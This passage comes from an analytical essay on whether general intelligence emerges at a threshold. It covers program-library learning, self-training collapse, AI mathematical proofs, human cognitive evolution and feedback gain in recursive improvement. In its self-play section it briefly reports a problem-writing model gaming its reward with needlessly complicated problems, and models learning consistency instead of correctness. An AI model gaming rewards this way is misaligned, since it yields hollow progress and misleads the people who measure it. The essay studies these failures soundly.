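Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that builds abstractions and chains them. It learns to write programs from examples. A task might pair the list 9, 2, 7, 1 with the list 1, 2, 7, 9, add some more pairs of the same kind, and require a program that turns each first list into the second. DreamCoder starts with a few basic operations and repeats a cycle of three stages:

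1. While awake, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, beginning with the ones it rates most probable, and runs each candidate to see whether the outputs are right. It keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. In the abstraction stage, it rewrites these solutions in equivalent forms to expose what they have in common. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number look quite different in basic operations, but both apply some operation to each element. DreamCoder extracts this pattern, which programmers call "map", and adds it to its library as a single function. It looks for functions that reduce the combined length of the library and the rewritten programs.
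3. In the dreaming stage, it assembles random programs from the library, turns them into practice problems and solves them. It then trains a neural network on these and on the real tasks it has solved, so that the network can suggest which functions a new problem calls for.

The next cycle begins with the larger library, so new functions can call older ones. On list problems, DreamCoder first learned "filter", which keeps only the elements that pass some test. It used filter to find the largest element of a list, and then used that function to find the nth largest. For example, if you remove 9 from the list 4, 9, 2, 7, the largest element left is 7, which is the second largest overall. To sort a list, DreamCoder took the nth largest element for each n in turn. It found this sorting program, which has five function calls, in under ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program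 has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take over 10^72 years.

A library saves so much time because the number of candidate programs is roughly b^d, where b is the number of functions available at each step and d is the number of calls in the program. Suppose a solution has 12 calls, there are 10 functions, and a computer tests a million candidates a second. Testing every 12-call program would take about 12 days. If the same four-call fragment appears twice in the solution, turning it into a function shortens the solution to six calls and the search to about two seconds. A second function, which combines the first with two other calls, shortens the solution to four calls and the search to about 0.02 seconds.

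| Library | Functions | Calls in the solution | Candidates | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original operations | 10 | 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| With the fragment as a function | 11 | 6 | 1.8 million | 2 seconds |
| With a second function built on the first | 12 | 4 | 20,736 | 0.02 seconds |
| With the first function and 89 useless ones | 100 | 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |

The last row shows that useless functions can cancel the whole saving, so a mind that builds abstractions must also choose well among them. DreamCoder's neural network helps by narrowing the choice at each step.

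Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems, such as turning a full name into initials. It solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. In another test, DreamCoder received numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and a few general operations on lists. It first built the basic tools of vector algebra, then a general form of the inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. After eight cycles, it had learned 93% of the laws and identities.

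These results support part of premise 2, because chaining can make otherwise hopeless problems solvable, but they don't support a sharp threshold. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with recursion and a few operations from 1959 Lisp, which was enough in principle to express any recursive function. It still took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. Across task types, DreamCoder generally solved more problems as its library grew deeper.

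DreamCoder also gives some indication of how far concept-making and planning depend on each other. Ellis and colleagues removed the abstraction stage in one version and the neural network in another. Both versions still solved problems, but never as many as the full system. The gap was widest in drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, where the full system solved nearly all the test problems and no alternative got beyond 60%. So the two abilities strengthened each other, but each was still useful alone. DreamCoder's planner is only partly general in Ruthenis's sense. The search can call a new function immediately, but the network that suggests when to call it needs training on dreams first.

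### Libraries written by language models

Language models seemed likely to make this method much more powerful because they can already program and describe their functions in words, but the early results were disappointing. *LILO* (2023) found that the models of its time were better at writing programs than at compressing a collection of programs into reusable functions. Compression is harder because a good function has to fit many programs at once.

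LEGO-Prover, another system from 2023, was meant to prove theorems with a growing library of lemmas, small results that help to prove larger ones. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined its published logs. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the final proving step. One appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. TroVE, a similar system that writes Python functions for mathematics problems, successfully reused a function three times in 3,201 questions. On some kinds of problem it did better when the researchers disabled reuse. They concluded that both systems had benefited mostly from making more attempts and correcting their own errors.

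In the follow-up *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that has no library. Using GPT-4o on a fifth of a standard test, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of the problems and the simpler method 23.1% when both had the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computing. When both methods had the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and lost nearly all of its lead.

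Xujie Si, a co-author of both critiques, also helped build a system with better results. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with DreamCoder's alternating wake and sleep phases. In the wake phase, the system tries to prove theorems and collects the intermediate results. In the sleep phase, it groups similar results, proposes a more general lemma for each group, and keeps the ones it can prove. It also discards lemmas it seldom uses, which keeps the library below a hundred. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system proved 19 of 66 number-theory problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates. A leading system without a lasting library proved 8 with the same model. DreamProver reused 58% of its lemmas, and they contributed to 71% of the theorems it proved.

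In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) report a smaller gain on a broader set. Their system stored 5,546 of its own proofs, which raised its success rate on 744 new theorems by about four percentage points. Lemmas drawn from the library at random didn't help, so the gain came from having relevant ones. The difference was larger on synthetic problems, where the system solved 19.8% with a growing library and 7.3% when the researchers kept resetting it.

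Outside mathematics, the benefit depends on what the model already knows. In *SkillAxe* (2026), language models compiled libraries of written instructions from practice tasks, and these libraries raised success on spreadsheet problems from 16% to 52%. A library of 22 instructions did as well as one of 69. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which some agents received a placebo consisting of irrelevant instructions of the same length. Instructions that the agents retrieved by keyword never did better than the placebo. When the researchers supplied exactly the right instruction, it made a decisive difference only if the model lacked the knowledge in that instruction.

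This may explain some of the earlier failures too. A language model learns most human concepts in training, so it will often have little need for the lemmas it writes while solving competition problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues raised the related possibility that their test problems had too little in common for reuse to help. The value of making new abstractions should be clearest at the edge of human knowledge, where there are few existing ones to use.

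### Where the signal comes from

Premise 3 is that a universal mind can build long chains of concepts without any outside signal. Errors make this difficult. If each link has a 99% chance of being sound, a chain of a hundred links is sound only 37% of the time. If the mind catches nine in ten of its mistakes, that rises to 90%. How far a mind can get alone therefore depends heavily on how well it can check its own work. Experiments with AI systems differ greatly in what does the checking.

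In board games, the rules provide the check. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody told it which moves were good, but at the end of every game a program applied the rules and recorded the winner. That result counts as an outside signal, although a person who knows the rules of Go could also apply them by thought alone, as the woman learning tic-tac-toe can with the rules of her game. Premise 3 is most plausible in fields like these, where a mind that has learned the rules can check its own results.

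The language model in *Absolute Zero* (2025) sets itself programming puzzles. Some require it to predict a program's output, others to find an input that gives a certain output, and others to write a program that fits a set of examples. Software runs the code to make sure that each puzzle is valid and to check the solutions, and the results supply the training signal. The model gets no reward for setting puzzles that it always or never solves, and among the rest it gets more for harder ones. This training used no problems written by people, and it raised average scores on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

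Most questions have no such checker, so researchers have tried using agreement among the model's own answers instead. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) have a model write questions on a topic and answer each one several times. For arithmetic and algebra, the most common answer counts as correct. For programming, the model writes tests that the code must pass.

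Training a model on the answers it gives most often can work for a while. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. It picks the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so it averages 54%. If training teaches it always to give its majority answer, its score rises to 70%. But it now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time, and further voting won't reveal the mistakes.

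Experiments show a similar early gain, but performance often then declines instead of levelling off. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on agreement initially worked about as well as training on true answers, but models could then learn to be consistent instead of correct. In one example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output, which guaranteed agreement. In these tests, majority voting helped only models already specialised in mathematics, and rewarding models for their own confidence failed in every case.

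Systems that also write their own questions can fail in another way. In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a model writes problems for another, and the majority answer serves as the solution. As the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces the plateaus of such systems to the problem-writer, which learns to get reward by writing needlessly complicated problems that teach the solver little. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that systems collapse by default when they fail to filter their training data or to tie their rewards to something real.

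Some attempts have succeeded. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model is trained on answers to reworded versions of a question, or on answers from a more slowly changing copy of itself, which makes it harder for the model to reward itself for a passing habit. This prevented the collapse, and in several settings the model matched or beat one trained on true answers. But the model would still be rewarded for an error it makes however the question is worded. *Search Self-play* (2025) avoids the problem by having the model write questions whose answers it can verify in documents it has looked up.

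These failures don't refute premise 3, because Ruthenis would not count the models as general intelligences and expects them to need outside signals. But they do show that the premise requires a mind to be able to find its own systematic errors. More thinking may not reveal those errors if it repeats them. People often fail to find their own errors too, which is one reason scientists publish their reasoning for others to criticize.

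Formal proof comes closest to what Ruthenis has in mind. DreamProver and ProofEvolve use Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so they can build on their own results without accumulating false ones. But a checker only establishes that a lemma is true, not that it is useful. LEGO-Prover also had a checker, yet it filled its library with lemmas it almost never used again. DreamProver had to test for usefulness as well, for example by counting how often it had used each lemma. A mind working alone would have to judge which of its true conclusions were worth pursuing.

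### Fixed modules and the mathematics of 2026

In 2023 Ruthenis thought that language models could not build new abstractions. Ruthenis's example is a model that reads "vulpnftj = -1" and then works out 3 + vulpnftj. The name is almost certainly new to the model, but the model already has a way of handling variables and only needs to fill in the name and the value. Ruthenis suggested that models do everything this way, by selecting from a huge tree of problem-solving modules, from "solve an equation" up to "do mathematical reasoning", and filling in the blanks. On this view, new modules come only from training. Ruthenis allowed that enough modules might eventually amount to general intelligence, but thought this an extremely inefficient way to get there.

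Some later evidence is consistent with the idea that models reuse parts. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that researchers can separately change a model's representations of what a program computes, the language it is in, and the strategy it uses. A model can therefore express the same idea in many forms without relearning it each time. This shows how much a model can do by recombining the abstractions it already has, but not whether it can form new ones.

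In *A Bear Case*, posted in March 2025, Ruthenis still expected none of the known ways of improving language models to lead to AGI. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, would make models reliable tools for certain kinds of task, but that the models would fail at other kinds.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, people can hardly improve on the standard approximate methods. One such problem is to place guards at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a guard at one end or both. A simple method never uses more than twice as many guards as necessary, and the result implies that guaranteeing even 1.9 times as many is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which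 nobody knows a fast method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies provided Lean versions. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI that month.

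Ruthenis's 2023 post cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs and the "stale" quality of the models' ideas as signs that they were only producing variations on existing human work. That evidence no longer holds. The claim that models only recombine existing ideas is harder to refute, because nobody can tell from a finished proof whether the system built a new module or combined old ones in an extraordinary way. But if recombination can produce a construction that had eluded specialists for over twenty years, we can no longer infer much about what a system can't do from the claim that it "only" recombines. Ruthenis's 2025 forecast holds up somewhat better, because computers can check answers in mathematics, and success there may not carry over to fields where they can't.

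The proofs also create a dilemma for the binary view. If inventing and using a new construction requires the general planner, AI systems had it by October 2026, and Ruthenis has to explain why growth did not become self-sustaining then, or show that it did. If it doesn't require the general planner, systems can make major discoveries without general intelligence, contrary to the 2023 claim that systems without it would lack truly transformative capabilities.

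Ruthenis could reply that the proper test is whether a system can invent a new field. In the 2023 post, Ruthenis calls inventing a field of science definitive proof of general intelligence, and argues that a system able to do this in mathematics would have the machinery to invent deception too. This test differs from proving a conjecture in at least one respect. Someone trying to prove a conjecture knows the exact statement to aim for, and Lean can confirm success, but the founder of a field also has to decide which definitions and questions are worth other people's time, and no checker can settle that.

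The line between the two is blurry, however, because people have often founded fields while working on someone else's problem. As Ye and colleagues point out, centuries of failed attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate led to non-Euclidean geometry. Turing's machine, a by-product of his work on provability, became a foundation of computer science. The construction in the Unique Games proof may be a one-off or the start of something larger. The best evidence will be how often later proofs use it for other problems, a test LEGO-Prover's lemmas failed.

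## Whether one change set humans apart from other animals

Humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, so both sides appeal to human evolution. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees and bonobos roughly 7 to 13 million years ago, and only our line built cities and telescopes. If one new ability made the difference, a machine might acquire it suddenly too. But human brains may simply do more of what ape brains do, or people may owe most of their abilities to what they learn from each other.

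### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, made one of the most detailed cases for a break. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as which of two objects is larger. But they argue that only humans reason about how relations resemble each other. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. According to Penn and colleagues, no other animal can:

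- form categories by structure instead of appearance
- see an analogy between relations that look different
- draw conclusions from logical or hierarchical relations between relations
- separate the role a thing plays from what the thing looks like
- reason about causes nobody can observe, such as beliefs and physical forces.

Many animals seem to pass tests of such abilities, and Penn and colleagues try to show that they pass by simpler means. In one common test, an animal shown two identical objects must choose another identical pair, and an animal shown two different objects must choose another mismatched pair. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have all succeeded. But an animal could also succeed by estimating how varied each display looks and choosing the pair that is about as varied. An experiment with two baboons and two people supports this explanation. Both species learned the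 task with displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people's performance barely changed. The baboons still did well when the icons matched but fell to chance when they differed, presumably because two different icons have so little variety that they are hard to tell from two identical ones.

The best evidence for analogy in an animal comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who judged in 1981 that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has replicated this. Later tests with geometric shapes showed that she was counting how many features changed and ignoring which ones. The evidence on maps is more mixed. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature can of soda in a scale model, then looked for the real can in the full-sized space. Six did better than chance. When all the hiding places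 looked identical, so that only position could help, two of the seven still beat chance. Penn and colleagues object that the four positions never changed, so these two might have learned them one by one.

These samples are very small, and an animal may fail a test for reasons unrelated to its reasoning ability. Still, the pattern holds across many kinds of task, though it doesn't support the idea of a yes-or-no property. Penn and colleagues reject the all-or-nothing view of symbolic thought. They think animals already combine simpler representations into more complex ones, and that different species approximate different features of a symbol system to different degrees. They also accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a reply in the same journal, suggests that the gap looks so sharp because all our close relatives have died out.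 If the only surviving dogs were chihuahuas and Great Danes, the difference between them would also seem to need a special explanation.

### Merge

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick propose a more specific change, a mental operation called Merge. It combines two items into a set, so "the" and "apples" become {the, apples}. It can then combine that set with another item to make {ate, {the, apples}}, and so on without limit. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick argue that no other species has this ability. Birdsong can follow complicated rules about the order of sounds, but they see no evidence that birds build units inside larger units, and they say that chimpanzees who learned signs couldn't do it either.

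In *All or nothing* (2019), Berwick and Chomsky argue that Merge appeared in a single step, because there is no such thing as half of it. They were replying to Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx, who had suggested two earlier stages. In the first, people could combine only separate items. In the second, they could also combine a phrase with a part of itself, as when "what" moves to the front in "guess what boys eat". Berwick and Chomsky argue that each stage is Merge with an added restriction, which makes it more complicated than Merge itself.

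That is a reasonable point about definitions but weak evidence about history, since evolution often reaches a simple result by a roundabout route. Berwick and Chomsky agree that a formally simple operation need not have evolved in one step, and that many other steps came before Merge, but they see no reason to divide Merge itself into smaller steps.

Even if Merge is all or nothing, its usefulness depends on memory. Someone who had Merge but could keep only two words in mind would produce only pairs of words, and an observer could easily conclude that they didn't have it. Merge would then have appeared all at once without bringing an immediate leap in ability.

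### A larger primate brain

In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that the brains of four men had an average of 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer responsible for much of perception and thought. They dissolved the tissue and counted cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In rodents, larger brains have sparser neurons, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have 86 billion. In primates, the number of neurons rises nearly in proportion to brain weight. A primate brain as heavy as ours should have about 93 billion, which is close to the human count, so by this measure the human brain is a large but otherwise ordinary primate brain.

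Humans have roughly two or three times as many neurons in the cortex as chimpanzees or gorillas, which have an estimated six to nine billion. An African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but only about 5.6 billion of them are in the cortex. However, a 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion in its cortex, so the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain human abilities. The number also doesn't rule out a new circuit, because a small change in wiring would hardly alter the total.

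Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, explain how more of the same could produce new abilities. By information capacity they mean how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. Species differ in this even on simple tasks, such as learning that the food is always under the odd one out of three objects:

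| Learner | Trials needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | still at chance after 4,800 |

Nothing in this task calls for grammar or an understanding of other minds, which suggests a general difference. (Children may also have a better idea of what an experimenter wants.)

Capacity can rise smoothly and still have a threshold effect. A learner who can hold only three items will never see the repeating pattern in ABAB, because AB and ABA don't contain one. An analogy has four terms, so it also exceeds that learner's capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a program that looks for short rules to describe a sequence. For very short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns became detectable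 at around four or five items.

They find the same limit in a comparison between a two-year-old child and Kanzi, a bonobo with similar experience of language. Over nine months, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while Kanzi's stayed at about 1.2. Kanzi understood much more than he produced, and could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. But he had trouble with sentences like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to his memory. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* mentions the linguist Robert Truswell's interpretation that Kanzi struggles with hierarchical syntax. On that view, he could follow word order but not treat "the peas and the sweet potatoes" as a single unit. The obvious way to separate the two explanations is to test him on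 sentences of equal length, with and without such units.

The capacity theory has trouble explaining the baboon experiment, because the baboons did worse with two icons than with sixteen, even though two are easier to remember. Defenders of the theory could answer that limited capacity led the baboons to learn the rule about variety. They may be right, but a theory that can attribute almost any failure to limited capacity is hard to test, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

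### Bonobo calls

Recent fieldwork suggests that apes combine meanings in the wild. *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (Berthet, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of combination. A "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer, and linguists call this combination trivial because the meanings add up. A "bad dancer" is someone who dances badly, not necessarily a bad person. This combination is non-trivial because one word changes the meaning of the other.

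Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for both kinds in wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo. From 400 hours of recordings they took 735 observations of calls, including 170 combinations, which they defined as two calls made within two seconds of each other. For each observation they noted which of 336 features were present, such as what the caller was doing. They treated calls that occurred in similar circumstances as similar in meaning, much as language models learn which words are related from the sentences they appear in. They found four combinations whose meaning depended on their parts, and classified three of them as non-trivial. A University of Zurich release, *Bonobos combine calls* (2025), quotes Townsend's conclusion that our ancestors were already combining calls extensively at least seven million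 years ago.

Critics dispute this. One reply, *Structure without semantics*, argues that the study contains "no evidence for bonobo compositionality". The study used almost twice as many features as combined calls, so some apparent patterns could easily be chance. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* raises another objection, that two calls in a row may be two separate messages. Japanese tits, for example, gather to mob a predator when they hear an alert call followed by a recruitment call. But a tit that hears "danger" and then "come here" from the same bird can work out what to do without combining the calls into a phrase. One sceptic in Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* proposed running the same analysis on bacteria, and said he would find it a challenge if it detected nothing there.

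Playing calls back to animals is slower but gives better evidence, because it shows what listeners understand. Zimmer (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees glanced only briefly at a loudspeaker when it played either of two calls alone. When it played the calls as a pair, which seems to mean a snake, some leapt into a tree.

Even if the bonobo findings hold up, they only concern pairs of calls. Merge requires the ability to use a pair as one part of something larger, and nobody has shown this in bonobo calls. Penn and colleagues had already granted that animals combine representations. Still, the findings make it more likely that the human ability developed from an older, simpler one.

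### Culture that accumulates

In the third account, most of the difference lies outside the individual brain. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. People can then learn to make bows, kayaks and fish traps instead of having to invent them all in one lifetime.

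Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, reads the research in much the same way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that an individual human without culture isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. He thinks modest improvements in watching others, imitating them and controlling fine movements took our ancestors past the threshold where culture could accumulate. He sees no sign of a new brain architecture, though he admits that a small part of the brain could matter a great deal. He says evidence of an important architectural difference between humans and other primates would influence him. Hanson calls this the standard account and says the literature largely agrees on it, but he overstates the agreement, since many specialists still argue that a new mental ability set humans apart.

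Other animals learn from each other. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia had failed for three months to work out how to get peanuts from a box. After the researchers trained two of them, 14 others learned how to do it. But animals seldom build on what they copy. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied solutions to the first two stages, but only three- and four-year-old children copied the longer solution to the third.

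In 2012 Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland used a mathematical model to study what makes culture accumulate. Their simulated groups could invent new traits and modify, combine or lose old ones. Small changes in how faithfully people copied each other were enough to start accumulation, without any major change in the brain. Modification and combination mattered less, and depended on faithful copying to preserve their results.

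A simpler version shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a band invents one skill from scratch in each generation, and also derives one new skill from every ten it already has. Some fraction of the old skills, the fidelity, passes to the next generation, and the rest are lost. The number of skills in the next generation is then (fidelity + 0.1) × the present number + 1. A band that starts with none will have:

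| Fidelity | After 50 generations | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 85% | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 89% | 39 | 87 | 100 |
| 91% | 64 | 632 | 2.1 million |

At 89%, the band loses 11 skills for every 100 it has and derives only 10, so it can never get beyond 100. At 91%, it loses 9 and derives 10, so growth has no limit. The eventual difference is enormous, even though nothing special happens in anyone's brain between 89% and 91%, but it is slow to appear. After 50 generations, or more than a thousand years, an observer would see one band with 39 skills and another with 64, and might not guess that only the second would grow past 100.

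This is the clearest reply to anyone who infers a sudden cause from the sudden rise of our species. But it is only a model, and it leaves out a great deal, including group size. Henrich has argued that people in Tasmania lost bone tools and other complex skills after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because a small population has fewer experts to copy. Other researchers dispute this explanation, but if he is right, people with fully modern brains can lose culture as well as gain it.

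### The long wait for civilisation

Bolhuis and colleagues date the first anatomically modern humans to about 200,000 years ago and the earliest undisputed symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, to about 100,000 years ago. They infer from this gap that language emerged late and quickly, in humans whose bodies were already modern, and that art, cities and the moon landings followed in a very short time.

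Both dates have since moved back. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco suggest that our species is about 300,000 years old, and shell beads from another Moroccan site are more than 140,000 years old. The ability to make such objects may also be older than the oldest ones found. All human groups learn language equally well, so the capacity for it is probably older than the first lasting split between living populations. In 2025, Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues dated that split to about 135,000 years ago.

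On any of these dates, people had modern brains and probably language for more than 100,000 years before they began farming, around 12,000 years ago. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. These populations had been separated for much longer than that, so a new mutation can't be the reason. A more plausible reason is a change in circumstances, such as the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age, or denser populations.

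The delay is a problem for simple versions of every account. In the model above, a band with 91% fidelity would acquire more skills over 300,000 years than there are atoms in the Earth. Real people must have been very close to the threshold or below it for most of that time, or something else held them back. If the binary view is right, a species can have general intelligence for thousands of generations without visibly taking off. Ruthenis allows for this by comparing early humans to a weak general intelligence. But if humans are the precedent, general intelligence produces fast growth only when the other conditions are also in place, and in the human case those took most of the time to develop.

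### What animals are missing

In the comments on Ruthenis's post, cfoster0 argued that animals lack only language and culture. On this view, apes and humans run similar learning algorithms, and humans became more capable because they could pass on what they learned. An animal that nobody can talk to can't learn the rules of a game from a description, even if it could follow them.

Ruthenis replied that the two explanations are the same, because nobody can have language and culture without that property. An animal that tries a new fruit learns in one go what the fruit is and whether to eat it, but language lets people learn about things they have never met, which in Ruthenis's view takes the general planner. The thread also included the question of why many more species don't have cultures like those of early humans, if the ordinary abilities of animals are enough for language. The threshold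 model answers part of this, since every species with slightly lower fidelity would stay on a low plateau. Ruthenis also conceded that animals might have the algorithm for general intelligence and use it with less impressive content. That concession greatly weakens the argument from human evolution, because the algorithm would then be older than our species and wouldn't explain what sets humans apart.

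Attempts to give animals language and culture are the most direct test. Several apes grew up among people who taught them symbols for years, but none mastered a human grammar. Yet deaf children who grow up without a sign language often invent gestures with a structure of their own. So people bring something to language that apes don't, and culture can't be the whole explanation. Penn and colleagues cite both facts, along with the case of a man whose brain damage left him unable to produce or understand sentences, but who still managed his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepted that animals fail the tests but asked whether external symbol systems might produce the gap. The man's case doesn't settle that question, because he had spent most of his life with language before he lost it.

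These facts show that human brains differ from ape brains, but not whether they have a new mechanism or more capacity. Several observations would help:

- If animals make steadily more errors as a task involves more items, capacity is probably the limit. If they fail at relations between relations even when there is very little to remember, they probably lack a mechanism.
- A circuit that exists in all humans and in no other primate, and without which people lose both grammar and analogy, would support a single change. So far the main differences that anatomists have found are in size and proportion.
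- If Neanderthals turned out to have had some human abilities and not others, the change must have come in stages.

### Machines trained on human culture

Much of this evidence applies poorly to AI. Our ancestors had to develop language and culture before they could benefit from them, while a language model is trained on the written record of both. If cfoster0 is right, such a model already has what other animals lack, and there is no reason to expect another threshold of the same kind.

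If Ruthenis is right that language requires the missing property, fluent models should have it. Ruthenis avoided this conclusion in 2023 by denying that models have language in the relevant sense and calling their communication a matter of reflexes. But if a system can write fluently on almost any subject without the property, human language is much weaker evidence that humans have it. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while a large model trains on trillions, so the two may also reach similar abilities in different ways.

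The threshold in copying hardly applies to machines, because a computer can copy a file perfectly. Whether machines accumulate knowledge depends more on what they keep, as the unused lemmas in LEGO-Prover's library showed.

The capacity account applies more easily to AI. Cantlon and Piantadosi compare brains with neural networks, which improved more from greater computing power than from specialised knowledge that researchers built in. But if this account is right, gradual change in human evolution is less reassuring than it seems. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and energy needs and the difficulty of birth constantly limited that growth. Developers can make a network ten times larger within a few years. If some ability needs room for four items instead of three, a machine could go from below that threshold to far above it from one model to the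 next.

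## When growth sustains itself

Shah asked Ruthenis why one more feedback loop would be much more powerful than the loops already running. Answering him requires measuring a loop's strength, which is usually done with the gain, k, the average further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. Growth with a gain of at least 1 is self-sustaining, meaning that it does not die out when outside help stops.

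### Gains below and above 1

Suppose engineers improve an AI system by one unit, and the better system helps them find another half unit. The half unit leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on. Each gain is k = 0.5 times the one before, and the total approaches 2. For any k below 1, the gains after the first unit are a copy of the whole series, k times as large. The total T is therefore 1 + kT, which gives T = 1/(1 − k).

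| Gain k | Total improvement | Rounds of feedback before 90% of it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |

Each extra 0.1 of gain adds more than the last. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a unit, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. If the gain of AI research rose by 0.1 every year, progress would steepen every year without any sudden change in how the systems worked. The formula also applies to steady outside help. If people contribute one unit in every round, the improvement per round climbs towards 1/(1 − k) units and levels off.

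At k = 1 the total no longer has a limit. This threshold is perfectly sharp, but only in the long run:

| Gain k | Total after 100 rounds | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 105 | 1,717 | 22 million |

With a gain of 1.001, the improvement per round takes about 700 rounds to double. If each round is a generation of AI models lasting three months, that is more than 170 years. An observer could watch a system for a long time without knowing which side of the threshold it was on, as with the two bands of early humans that differed slightly in how faithfully they copied.

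### The Chicago pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the gain with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built by Enrico Fermi's team. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape from the pile. Here k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Adding bricks raises k because a neutron then passes more uranium on its way out.

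Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Before finishing the 57th, the team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942 they drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as the formula predicts for a gain below 1. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches, and this time the count kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

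The gain was 1.0006. The growth was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. Without them, the gain was 0.9946. If the neutrons released at once had produced a gain of 1.0006 by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at that gain takes nearly 1,200 rounds in either case, so the doubling time differs only because the rounds differ in length.

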